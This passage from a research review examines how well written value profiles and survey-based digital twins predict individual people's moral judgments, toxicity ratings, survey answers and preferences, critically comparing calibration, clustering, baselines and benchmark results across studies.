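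The judge was Gemini, which had also written the profiles. A phrase like "traditional values" may suggest the same set of opinions to one language model as to another, even if many people would read it more narrowly. Human judges would show whether the link between profile and prediction is clear to the people who are supposed to read and correct profiles. Having several people judge each pair would also show which phrases people interpret differently. But even a perfect score from human judges would not show that a profile describes its rater accurately.

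### Calibration overall and within groups

The decoder's probabilities also need to be accurate, especially if a system acts only when it is confident. Sorensen and colleagues plotted the decoders' probabilities against how often their predictions were right, and found close agreement. Decoders that received other kinds of information about the rater were similarly well calibrated, so the result reflects how the decoders were trained rather than an advantage of profiles.

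A decoder can be well calibrated across all raters but poorly calibrated for particular kinds of people. Suppose a decoder is always 70% confident, and is right 80% of the time about people who stress liberty and 60% of the time about people who stress loyalty. If the groups are equally large, the decoder is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second.

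Parappan and Henao try to prevent this. Their model learns a separate set of numbers for each value group and adds them to its representation of the text. Training penalizes the model when its average prediction for a group differs from that group's answers. To check calibration, they sort each group's predictions into ten bins by predicted probability, compare each bin with the actual frequency, and fit a line. A slope of 1 and a bias of 0 are ideal, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. The table gives averages across groups for DICES and for the duties in ValuePrism, which they divide into three themes.

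| Training method | Duties: slope | Duties: bias | DICES: slope | DICES: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each item only | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Random groups, no penalty | 1.24 | −0.06 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Real groups, no penalty | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Real groups with penalty | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

The penalty clearly improves calibration, but the grouping matters more for ranking cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's ranking of cases on the duties scores 0.62 with random groups, 0.77 with real groups and 0.78 when the penalty is added.

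These groups contain annotations rather than people, so if Rosa judged one case out of care for someone and another out of respect for the law, the two judgments would go into different groups. This avoids assigning her a single fixed type, but the model must be given her reason in advance. On DICES, the groups are demographic categories such as women, Indian raters or Generation Z, which Parappan and Henao describe as proxies for cultural perspectives. Neither set of results shows whether probabilities are calibrated for any one person. Testing that would require many judgments from each person.

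### Grouping raters under a shared profile

Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well a few shared profiles can replace individual ones. Their clustering method doesn't require raters to have judged the same instances, because it compares raters through the decoder's predictions. It works as follows:

1. Choose candidate profiles at random. The researchers used 100.
2. Run the decoder on every instance with every candidate.
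3. For each rater and candidate, add up the log loss on the rater's fitting judgments.
4. Start with as many candidates as there are to be clusters, and assign each rater to the one with the lowest loss.
5. Try replacing one chosen candidate at a time, keep any replacement that lowers the total loss, and stop when none does.

Here is an invented table of losses for three raters:

| Rater | Honesty before kindness | Kindness before honesty | Depends on the circumstances |
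|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Amina | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

With one cluster, "circumstances" has the lowest total loss, 9.5, although it is nobody's best profile. Suppose the search for two clusters starts with "kindness" and "circumstances". Ben joins "kindness" and the others join "circumstances", for a total of 1.5 + 3.0 + 3.5 = 8.0. Replacing "kindness" with "honesty" lowers the total to 7.5. Replacing "circumstances" with "kindness" then lowers it to 6.0, and no further swap helps. Rosa and Amina end up under "honesty" and Ben under "kindness". A new rater joins the cluster whose profile gives the lower loss on her fitting judgments. Because the method changes one profile at a time, it can miss a better combination.

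The researchers scored the clusters by training a decoder to predict judgments from the shared profiles and testing it on new raters. With two clusters, the shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information in the demonstrations on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. Individual profiles kept 71% and 74%. With eight clusters, the shared profiles kept about as much as individual ones on both datasets.

Gemini wrote each shared profile for one rater, but the clustering method now uses it for many others. If Rosa's own profile predicts her judgments no better than one of eight profiles written for other people, its accuracy is little evidence for any detail specific to her. However, the clustering method picks profiles by how well they predict, while the encoder got no such feedback when it wrote Rosa's. This selection may make up for a shared profile that describes her less well.

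The profiles for the two DICES clusters differ mainly in overall sensitivity. One mentions a "Narrow definition of toxicity" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm". Distinctions such as "Context and intent matter" appear only with four clusters. So profiles on DICES may mostly contribute information about how readily a rater calls something toxic, a concern the sample profiles raised earlier.

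The hate-speech data and ValuePrism are harder to group. Their clusters keep at least 20% of the information but do much worse than individual profiles. This is unsurprising for ValuePrism, whose "raters" are about 4,500 different values, rights and duties, many of which will have no close match among 100 random candidates. In the hate-speech data, people seem to object to different things, and their profiles mention tolerance of profanity, discomfort with stereotyping and acceptance of strong opinions. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate real variety from a failure to find the right groups. The method also has only about 20 judgments on average for assigning a new hate-speech rater to a cluster, compared with about 200 on DICES.

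### Clusters and demographic groups

The clusters predicted judgments better than the best single demographic category in each of the three large datasets that record demographics. Two clusters beat country on DICES, and four beat religiosity on the hate-speech data and political ideology on OpinionQA. The comparison favours the clusters, though, because the method assigns each rater to a cluster using her past judgments, while a demographic group uses one fact about her.

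On OpinionQA, the clusters largely match political ideology. One consists almost entirely of people who call themselves conservative, and another mostly of people who call themselves liberal, although neither the encoder nor the clustering method had this information. This match with raters' own descriptions of their politics supports the profiles in one respect, but it also suggests that many OpinionQA profiles describe political camps more than individuals. On DICES, the four clusters differ little in their mix of recorded demographic groups.

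Parappan and Henao measure how much disagreement about a DICES conversation remains once they know each rater's group. Gender alone removes 2% of the disagreement, while gender, ethnicity, age, country and education together remove 51%. This doesn't contradict the finding that clusters cut across demographic groups, because disagreement would fall a good deal even if demographics had nothing to do with the ratings. The categories allow 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 combinations, and only about 60 people rated each conversation, so many combinations will contain just one rater and therefore no disagreement.

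### Simulating a population

Researchers can use a trained decoder and a collection of profiles to predict how a population of raters would judge a new instance. Sorensen and colleagues used this to predict which instances people would disagree about. For each instance, they drew 100 profiles that the encoder had written without seeing any judgment of that instance, and had the decoder estimate the probability of each possible judgment under each profile. They then calculated how often two raters simulated this way would agree.

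Suppose one rater's profile gives an 80% chance of "toxic" and another's gives 30%. Both raters say "toxic" with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and "not toxic" with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so they agree 38% of the time.

The researchers compared these estimates with actual agreement on the hate-speech data, ValuePrism and Habermas. They left out PRISM, where no two raters judged the same item, and DICES and OpinionQA, where they treated all raters as having judged every item. Predicted and actual agreement were positively correlated on all three datasets, and the correlation was statistically significant on the hate-speech data and ValuePrism. But the predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in actual agreement (R² < 0.2).

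This R² is low partly because a typical instance had only about five raters, which makes measured agreement very rough. When five people choose between two options, the share of pairs who agree can only be 100%, 60% or 40%. If 80% of all raters would call a comment toxic, five of them will still be unanimous about a third of the time and split three to two about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect simulation would therefore have an R² well below 1. Sorensen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method has some explanatory power but isn't yet precise.

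It is also unclear how much of that power comes from the profiles. A decoder without a profile also gives a probability for each answer, and a 50% probability for "toxic" implies that raters will often disagree. Comparing estimates made with and without profiles would show what the profiles add.

### Whether individual predictions add up

Accurate predictions for individuals can still produce an inaccurate population, for example when each person is assigned their most likely answer. If ten people each have a 70% chance of calling an action wrong, the best guess for each is "wrong". These guesses will be right about seven times in ten, but the simulated population will be unanimous. Averaging the probabilities instead gives the right figure of 70%, if the decoder is calibrated.

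The mixture of people matters as well. Wu and Bodhwani write the distribution of answers in a population as a weighted sum over groups that don't overlap and together include everyone:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*(*g*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *y* is an answer to question *x*, *g* is a group and *w*(*g*) is its share of the population. Suppose strict raters call a comment toxic 90% of the time and lenient raters do so 20% of the time. In a dataset with 60% strict raters, 62% of judgments would be "toxic", compared with 41% in a population with 30% strict raters. Using the dataset's mix to estimate the population's total would give a figure 21 points too high, even if every individual prediction were correct. Drawing 100 profiles at random from a dataset reproduces the mix of people who took part, often crowdworkers.

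Clusters make the weights harder to set. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every component counts equally, splitting one viewpoint into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Weighting also can't restore a viewpoint that is missing from the pool. So a simulation built from profiles needs its own comparison with a sample of the population it is meant to represent, ideally with separate results for groups within it.

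### Matching a population without describing anyone

Researchers can also match a population's judgments without modelling any of its members. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) do this with Dynamic Moral Profiling. Their data come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others say whether the poster was in the wrong, and include 1,618 dilemmas and about 52,000 verdicts with reasons.

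The researchers used Kaleido to extract values from the reasons and merged them into a list of 60. They estimated how often people mention each value when discussing each topic, pulling each estimate towards the value's overall frequency. For a dilemma with 40 human verdicts, they drew 40 profiles at random from the topic's distribution. Each profile was a short list of weighted values, such as autonomy 0.5, care 0.3 and honesty 0.2. A language model gave one verdict per profile, and the researchers compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the share among people.

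| Dilemmas | Gap when several models vote | Gap with sampled profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 22 points | 8 points |
| Main dataset, least agreement among people | 31 points | 5 points |
| 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values | 24 points | 11 points |

The result on the 300 extra dilemmas is the fairest estimate, because the value frequencies in the main dataset come from discussions of the test dilemmas themselves.

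The gain is largest where people disagree most, possibly just because profiles make the models' answers vary. Without profiles, models tend to repeat the same verdict, so any variation will help when people are evenly split. The detail in the 60 values probably helps, though, because profiles that Russo and colleagues built from six broad moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement. Profiles drawn from the 60 values with equal probability would be a closer control, because they would add variety without any information about what people on the forum care about.

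These are not value profiles of the kind an encoder writes for Rosa. Nobody on the forum need hold the combination of values in any of the 40 profiles, and the method makes no prediction about who will give which verdict. The population is also a narrow one, made up of people who choose to judge strangers on an English-language forum. And they judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten. (In a check with human readers, answers about the main facts of the story agreed 86% to 92% of the time across the two versions.)

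### When a profile bears only indirectly on the question

In the 2025 experiments, the encoder writes each profile from the same kind of judgment that the decoder has to predict. For example, a profile based on toxicity ratings helps predict toxicity ratings. In ordinary use, the available information may be much less related to the question. Rosa might ask how to calm down after a row with her sister, and a system might have only a record of how she talks about her job and hobbies.

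*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 3,504 invented people and 12,239 conversations written by language models. Each person has a chat history about work and leisure. In one task, the model must work out the person's dominant personality trait from the history and respond to a distressing event with a suitable strategy for managing emotions, given that trait. In the other, it must decide whether the person's job and leisure activities belong to the same type in a standard classification of vocational interests. The table gives each method's average accuracy across six models.

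| What the model gets | Strategy | Job and leisure |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| The full chat history | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Passages with a similar meaning to the question | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| A summarised profile | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| The history, after training on similar examples | 18.0% | 84.0% |

A summarised profile works better than the full history or retrieved passages on both tasks. This is consistent with the idea that a summary can be easier to use than its source. But the profile improves the choice of strategy by less than three points, which is hardly a useful gain.

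Training helped a lot with jobs and leisure but not with strategies. The trained models learned to word their responses much more like the reference answers, so personalisation would have seemed to be working if only wording had been tested.

To find out what went wrong, Jiang and colleagues gave the trained models some of the missing steps. Supplying the inference about the person's character raised strategy accuracy only from about 18% to 21–22%. When the history stated the preferred strategy outright, the models were always right. So they could use a stated preference but hadn't learned which strategies go with which traits. Training on worked reasoning that spelled out the trait and its link to a strategy improved accuracy by 44 points on the strategy task and 8 points on the other task.

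Jiang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic test. It is limited as evidence about people because its correct strategies are based on average links between personality and ways of managing emotions, not on real people's stated preferences. A model could score 100% by applying these averages to everyone with a given trait, which would repeat the stereotyping that individual profiles are meant to reduce. Jiang and colleagues warn that such links should never override what a user says she wants.

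The benchmark is still relevant to value profiles because it shows how little an accurate description may help with a different kind of question. The description "Puts honesty ahead of sparing people's feelings" helps predict whether Rosa will accept a blunt remark to a friend. It is much less useful for predicting how she would like to be comforted, so a decoder that predicts her moral judgments well may have no basis for predicting that preference.

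## Evidence from surveys of real respondents

The profiles in the rating experiments mostly described how a person judges one kind of thing, such as rude comments. Large social surveys ask the same person about religion, taxes, divorce, immigration and trust in strangers, so researchers can check whether her views on some subjects predict her answers on others. Some surveys also ask people the same questions twice, which shows how consistent their answers are.

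### Predicting answers to the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks people about their social, political, economic and religious views. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the answers to 253 of its questions into first-person statements. An answer of "very secure" to a question about safety, for instance, became "I feel very secure these days." The dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers about 93,000 people in more than 70 countries, with an average of 242 answers each. It has 929 statements, one for each possible answer, and a second version merges answers that lean the same way, leaving 567.

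In each test, a model was given between 50 and 200 of a person's statements and had to pick that person's statement on 39 other questions, spread over 13 topics. The tests covered 800 people and used three different sets of 39 questions. Because the model reads the statements themselves rather than a summary of them, this tests demonstrations written as sentences, not value profiles.

With 200 statements, ten then-current language models chose the right merged statement between 55% and 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 64.7%. The table compares GPT-4o with some simpler methods and a model the researchers trained.

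| Method | Merged answers | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| The most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| The usual answer of the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

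None of the ten models were more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The individual's statements did help GPT-4o, raising its accuracy on merged answers from 54.8% to 60.6% with 50 statements and to 63.5% with 200. But a model that hasn't been trained on this survey lacks information about how people usually answer it, and the statements only just made up for that.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics can't substitute for a person's values. Their GPT-4o results support this only weakly, because demographic facts alone did about as well as 50 value statements on merged answers and better than 200 on exact answers. Their training results are much stronger evidence. On merged answers, a model trained and tested on demographics reached 67.4%, while one trained and tested on value statements reached 73.5%. Compared with always choosing the most common answer, demographics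 added about 2 points and statements added 8 or 9. On OpinionQA, demographics slightly outperformed written profiles, but the demographics there included party and ideology.

Training raised the small model's average over both versions from 46.2% to 67.7%. Always giving the most common answer would score 56.8%, so about half of this gain is possible without information about the individual. The other half is roughly as large as the gain from demonstrations on OpinionQA. As on OpinionQA, the model was tested on new people but had trained on other people's answers to all 253 questions.

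A much simpler method comes close to the trained model. It finds the respondents who share the most answers with the person and predicts their most common answer to the new question. But it uses data from about 92,000 people, while the trained model uses at most 1,600 per question. When both had 1,600, the simple method fell to 70.4% on merged answers and 54.4% on exact ones.

Accuracy also varied between groups of people. Jiang and colleagues measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, averaged over 13 ways of dividing people up, such as by income. One version of GPT-4o and the largest Llama model tested both averaged 63.7% accuracy, but the average standard deviation was 2.87 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.94 for Llama. Training reduced the small model's average standard deviation from 2.97 to 2.22 and raised its accuracy by 18 points in South America, where it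 had done worst.

Some of this inequality may come from how varied each group's answers are, rather than from the model. Respondents in Oceania, all from New Zealand, gave less varied answers than people elsewhere, which makes them easier to predict. Comparing the model's accuracy for each group with the accuracy of always guessing that group's most common answer would separate this effect from the model's own.

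### Profiles written in expert roles

In IndieValueCatalog, the predicting model has to infer what 200 statements have in common. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has a language model make such inferences beforehand. It assigns Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 roles, such as sociologist of religion, criminologist and moral philosopher, with one for each of the survey's 13 topics and one for demographics. In each role, the model reads a person's answers on that topic and fills in a form. The moral philosopher's form covers the person's main principles and their views on dishonesty, personal freedom, violence and privacy. The 14 forms make up a profile, and another model call answers the survey as the person described.

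The researchers did this for 480 people, 40 from each of 12 countries. They compared the profiles with IndieValueCatalog's statements, with the plain questions and answers, and with Anthology, a method that turns survey answers into a life story.

| What the model gets | Accuracy on the questions behind the profile | Accuracy on a withheld topic |
|---|---|---|
| ExpertIVS profile | 90.8% | 57.4% |
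| Anthology life story | 69.2% | 54.5% |
| Plain questions and answers | – | 53.0% |
| IndieValueCatalog statements | – | 52.1% |

The headline figure of 90.8% measures only how much of the survey information the written profiles retain. One profile, for instance, describes an 18-year-old American woman who thinks incomes should be more equal and favours more government ownership of business, so anyone who reads it can answer the matching survey questions.

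The last column is a much better test. For each topic, the researchers removed that topic's form and had the model answer its questions from the other twelve and the demographics. This comes close to writing a profile from one part of a person's life and testing it on another. The profile beat the statements by 5.3 points, which is some evidence that organising the answers helps. (The life-story and plain-answer scores on withheld topics come from only 60 of the 480 people, so those gaps are less certain.)

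The 57.4% accuracy is hard to judge. The scoring is lenient, since any two answers from 1 to 4 on a ten-point scale count as a match. The results also include no comparison with always predicting the most common answer, even though accuracy was higher on topics where people largely agreed. Nobody tested the same forms without the expert roles, so the gain might come from the headings rather than from roles such as "criminologist".

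The gain also varied widely by country. It was 13.7 points in Britain, 11.1 in the United States and 9.0 in Germany, but only 1.3 in China, 1.0 in Kenya and 0.1 in Egypt. Wang and colleagues suggest that structured profiles help most in countries with more conflicting values. Another possibility is that Gemini is better at inferring which opinions go together in Britain than in Kenya.

Removing demographics lowered accuracy on withheld topics from 57.4% to 54.8% but hardly changed accuracy on the original questions. Religion had the largest gain over the statements, at 8.7 points. The demographic form states the person's religion, so some of that gain may owe little to the description of the person's values.

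Wang and colleagues also removed the demographics and asked the model to guess them from the value descriptions. It always recognised Germans as German but got the age of Kenyans right only 10% of the time. So a profile can hint at a person's demographics without stating them.

Finally, the researchers had the simulated people debate for 40 rounds on topics such as accepting newcomers. Two language models judged how well each speaker's remarks fitted the person's profile and survey answers. They gave ExpertIVS 92 out of 100 and the IndieValueCatalog statements 81. These scores are good evidence that the model follows the profile, but not of what the real people would have said, because none of them debated.

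### A summary or the full record

Researchers have also compared summaries directly with the records they summarize, with conflicting results. Much of this work uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset published by Toubia and colleagues in 2025. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions, mostly about personality but also about reasoning ability, attitudes to money and everyday purchases. Ye, Deng and Candogan report in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) that the dataset's own summaries predict less well than the full transcripts. But summaries did about as well as full records in Peng and colleagues' studies of the same panel, and only slightly worse in Park and colleagues' interview-based simulation.

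In Kinzinger and Hartmann's German study, models given the full set of a person's other answers predicted better from the raw answers than from a summary, by 0.3 to 9.8 points depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the models had only the demographics and a quarter of the other answers, all three made predictions that correlated more strongly with people's actual answers if they used a summary. A summary seems to help a model identify what a few answers have in common, but it also loses details that can help predict the answer to a particular question.

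A Dutch study supports the same conclusion. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used the LISS panel, which surveys the same households every year. They used 500 people's answers to earlier one-off surveys on other subjects to predict those people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023. GPT-5.4 wrote a profile of each person, and three models made the predictions. The figures are the percentages of answers predicted exactly.

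| What the model gets | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 47.8 | – | – |
| 34 background facts | 50.7 | 48.6 | 51.5 |
| Background and profile | 52.1 | 49.7 | 52.8 |
| Background, profile and past answers with similar wording | 52.9 | 51.0 | 53.6 |
| Background, profile and past answers with similar meaning | 53.1 | 51.0 | 53.4 |

Adding the profile to the background facts improved predictions by just over one point, and adding a handful of relevant past answers improved them by about one more, so the profile must have left out something useful from the record. Jia and colleagues did not test the full record on its own, so their study can't show whether the record would have beaten the profile.

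Ye and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They divided each profile into three parts: the person's background and beliefs, how they make decisions, and what they prefer and can afford. For each of 100 people, the same model also wrote a free-form profile of matched length from the same transcript. Two small versions of GPT-5.4 then used the profiles to predict answers to held-out questions.

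The structured profile beat the raw transcript by 1.27 points with one model and 1.19 with the other. It beat the free-form profile by 1.05 and 0.57 points, but only the first of these leads was statistically significant. So brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, but the structure adds very little. Questions about buying products made up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, neither lead over the free-form profile was significant, and the lead over the transcript was significant with only one of the models.

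They also varied how far the profile writer could go beyond the person's answers. Letting it guess from demographics, or from several answers that suggested the same thing, made no significant difference. Sorensen and colleagues let their encoder speculate, but this result gives some reason to doubt that speculation is worth the risk of describing someone wrongly.

### Repeat interviews and headline scores

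Several of these datasets include repeat answers. In the table, the best predictions for the General Social Survey come from interviews and survey answers, the best for Twin-2K-500 come from the full record, and the best for the purchase questions come from a short profile.

| Questions | Answers people repeated | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 79.5% | 72.8% |
| Held-out tasks in Twin-2K-500 | 81.7% | 72% |
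| Purchase questions in Twin-2K-500 | 85.0% | 62–63% |

The last row is much less encouraging than the normalised accuracy of 0.88 usually quoted for Twin-2K-500. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested whether a model could predict if 30 people would buy 20 products at stated prices. Given the full transcript, the model matched 57% of the answers people gave on one occasion and 56% of those they gave on another. A description of two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, raised these figures to 62% and 63%, although it drew on only seven survey questions. People's inconsistency between occasions can't explain the remaining gap of over 20 points.

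Published figures for normalised accuracy in the simulation of 1,052 people also vary. Peng and colleagues quote 85% for twins built from interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann give 83% for interview-based twins, 86% when survey answers are added, and 74% for demographics alone. Dividing the study's average accuracies gives 92%, higher than any of these figures, so small differences in normalised accuracy between studies mean little.

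### What a long record adds

None of these ratios shows how much of the accuracy depends on knowing the person. Peng and colleagues set out to measure this in 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to views on hiring by algorithm. For each outcome, they measured accuracy, with credit for near misses, and the correlation between predictions and answers across people.

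| What the model gets | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Over 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 compared with no personal information, and the difference from demographics was not statistically significant. The correlations are kinder to the full record, which does help to tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The model that knew nothing about anyone scores above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

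Changing the model did not solve the problem. The researchers tried several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the participants' earlier answers. The highest correlation was 0.232, from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

Personal information helped much more in the German study. With one model, accuracy rose from about 65% with no personal information to 76% with the full set of answers. The difference between the studies is probably due in large part to their questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann held out a random fifth of the questions from a survey about jobs, housing, income and migration, where one fact often implies another. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, which is closer to what a value profile is for.

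### People with unusual answers

Low average error can also hide failures on the people who most need an individual description. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had language models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and fill in a personality questionnaire as each of them. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, the model Gemma had an average error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. Both errors are lower than the 0.68 that comes from drawing scores at random from a reference population, but random draws are a weak baseline.

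GPT-4's average error on the same trait was 0.50, but it was about 0.2 among the quarter of people with the highest scores and about 1.1 among the quarter with the lowest. The average error was low because the model described most people as open, and most of them were. The study is small and its models are old, but reporting errors separately for high and low scorers, as Di Cursi and colleagues do, would suit value profiles too. If Rosa is much stricter about privacy than most people, the average error over all raters is a poor guide to how well a profile predicts her judgments.

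Predictions in other surveys also cluster towards the middle. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also more accurate for people with moderate politics, more education or higher incomes. Jia and colleagues found that accuracy differed little by gender, age or type of household, but their models did much worse on people whose pattern of answers was rare and on questions where opinion was divided.

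Jia and colleagues also sorted respondents into groups with similar answers, first using the real answers and then the predicted ones. They scored how well the two groupings matched, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance. Nearly every combination of model and information scored close to 0. The best scored 0.13, so a researcher who used the predictions to find out which people think alike would get the wrong groups.

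### Which results concern values

Much of this evidence does not concern values. Only seven of the 183 test questions in the German study concern attitudes, values or personality. The personality questionnaire is also weak evidence about values, since an outgoing person and a shy one may agree about when it is right to lie.

Structured profiles mostly improve predictions about shopping. In Ye and colleagues' study, adding the section on a person's preferences and what they can afford raised accuracy on purchases by 3.4 points with one model and 2.6 with the other. On another task, about public policies such as a carbon tax, the gains were only 0.2 and 0.6 points. There is little reason to expect a larger gain on moral questions, particularly because the added section covers budgets, risk and willingness to pay.

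The World Values Survey is much closer to the subject, though it also includes questions about how happy people are and how corrupt they think officials are. The table shows how much 200 statements helped GPT-4o on some of the survey's topics, using merged answers.

| Topic | No statements | 200 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 37.2% | 72.8% |
| Migration | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| Trust and membership of organisations | 53.9% | 71.8% |
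| Ethical values and norms | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Political systems | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Economic values | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Priorities for the country | 34.7% | 30.0% |

A person's other answers clearly carry useful information about their views on religion and ethics. Some of this information is very direct, because the model sees most of the person's other answers on the same topic, and someone who believes in hell probably believes in God. When Wang and colleagues withheld all of a person's answers on the topic, predictions from their expert profiles were still right for 68% of the religious questions and 67% of the ethical ones under their more lenient scoring. On economic values and national priorities, 200 statements didn't improve GPT-4o's predictions at all. A trained model might do better, so this doesn't prove that the answers contain no information about those topics.

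Two studies appear to disagree about how well answers to political questions can be predicted. Jia and colleagues list politics and values among the subjects where predictions came closest to people's answers, but they compared the overall spread of answers. Peng and colleagues compared predictions with each person's answers and found lower correlations on political questions than on others. The second result matters more for value profiles, which are meant to predict individual people's judgments.

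Correlations were also lower on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. The twins were more likely than the people they imitated to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. This is a particular problem for predicting values, because a model may give the more generous answer even when the person's record suggests they would not.

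## Experiments that select or train the text for predictive accuracy

In the rating and survey experiments, researchers scored a description only after a model had written it. They can also use a person's choices earlier, to decide which sentences to keep or to train the model that writes them. This should produce descriptions that predict better, but it rewards any wording that helps prediction, whether or not it is true of the person. Most of the evidence so far concerns preferences between chatbot replies, choices of films and books, and students' arithmetic, so it is only indirect evidence about values.

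### Choosing principles by their votes

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the method of constitutional AI. They start from a set of choices between pairs of texts and look for written principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The aim is to find the constitution *c*, a list of at most *n* principles, that maximises

agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*ₘ(*c*)), subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*

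Here *p*ₒ stands for the original choices and *p*ₘ(*c*) for the choices that model *M* makes when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage that match. The procedure has five steps:

1. Show a model one pair and the person's choice, and ask for rules that might explain it. One of the two standard prompts asks for rules that pick out bad replies, so that the candidates include unflattering ones.
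2. Group candidates that have similar meanings.
3. Keep one candidate at random from each group.
4. Ask a model which text in each pair every remaining principle favours, or whether it is irrelevant to the pair.
5. Drop principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keep the top *n*, usually five.

The method uses predictive accuracy only to select among principles already written, but this selection makes a large difference. In one test, the researchers built 30 choices from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The selected principles reproduced 87% of the choices, while principles drawn at random from the groups reproduced 52%, about the rate expected from guessing.

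Selection can still keep a wrong explanation. One constitution for this dataset includes a preference for humorous interactions between pets and their owners, which wasn't one of the three rules. Presumably the replies about cats also tended to be funnier.

Ranking by net votes also favours broad rules over accurate ones. Findeis and colleagues tested several rules on 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed chatbots. A rule favouring overly long replies applied to 97% of pairs and was right on 57% of those, for a net score of about 700 votes. A rule favouring numbered lists was right more often, on 62% of the pairs it applied to, but it applied to only 46% of all pairs, so its net score was about 570. Nearly every pair of replies differs in length, but few differ in how they treat honesty or privacy, so the ranking will tend to put style above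 values.

### Old choices and new ones

Findeis and colleagues picked two Chatbot Arena users because their preferences differed, and wrote a constitution for each. Because each user had made so few choices, they tested each constitution on the same choices used to write it. Their main test on new choices used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged every pair. They used 65 pairs to write the principles and another 65 to test them. The table gives GPT-4o's average accuracy.

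| Choices to predict | No principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| User A's 12 old choices | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| User B's 9 old choices | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| AlpacaEval, new choices | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, new choices with every label reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The gains amount to about one extra choice for user A and half a choice for user B. Each user's principles did not help with the other's choices, which fits the claim that the principles capture individual differences. But three principles can fit a dozen known choices without helping to predict the next one.

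On new AlpacaEval choices, the principles made GPT-4o slightly worse at predicting what most people preferred. They helped a great deal when the researchers reversed the labels, so the model can follow rules that go against its usual choices. But reversing the answers GPT-4o gave without the principles scored 72.3% on the reversed labels, better than using the principles. The principles may have worked mainly by getting the model to pick the worse reply.

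Findeis and colleagues also wrote one set of principles from 100 choices of the more helpful reply and another from 100 choices of the more harmless reply. Each set improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions of 1,000 new choices of the same kind. But the AlpacaEval labels are majority votes, and they drew the helpfulness and harmlessness choices at random from a large dataset, so none of the results shows that a constitution predicts one person's new choices.

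### Checking guesses about a user

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tests predictions of individual users' new choices. For each user, a language model looks at past pairs of replies, guesses which one the user preferred and gives a reason. The method discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. It repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts some of the user's other choices, used for validation. From those reasons, the model writes a persona, a short description of the user. The method then uses the persona in a similar search for the most informative past choices to show as examples.

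In the first round, the model has no information about the user, so its guesses will tend to be right where the user's taste is ordinary. The filter may therefore discard the choices that would reveal most about an unusual person.

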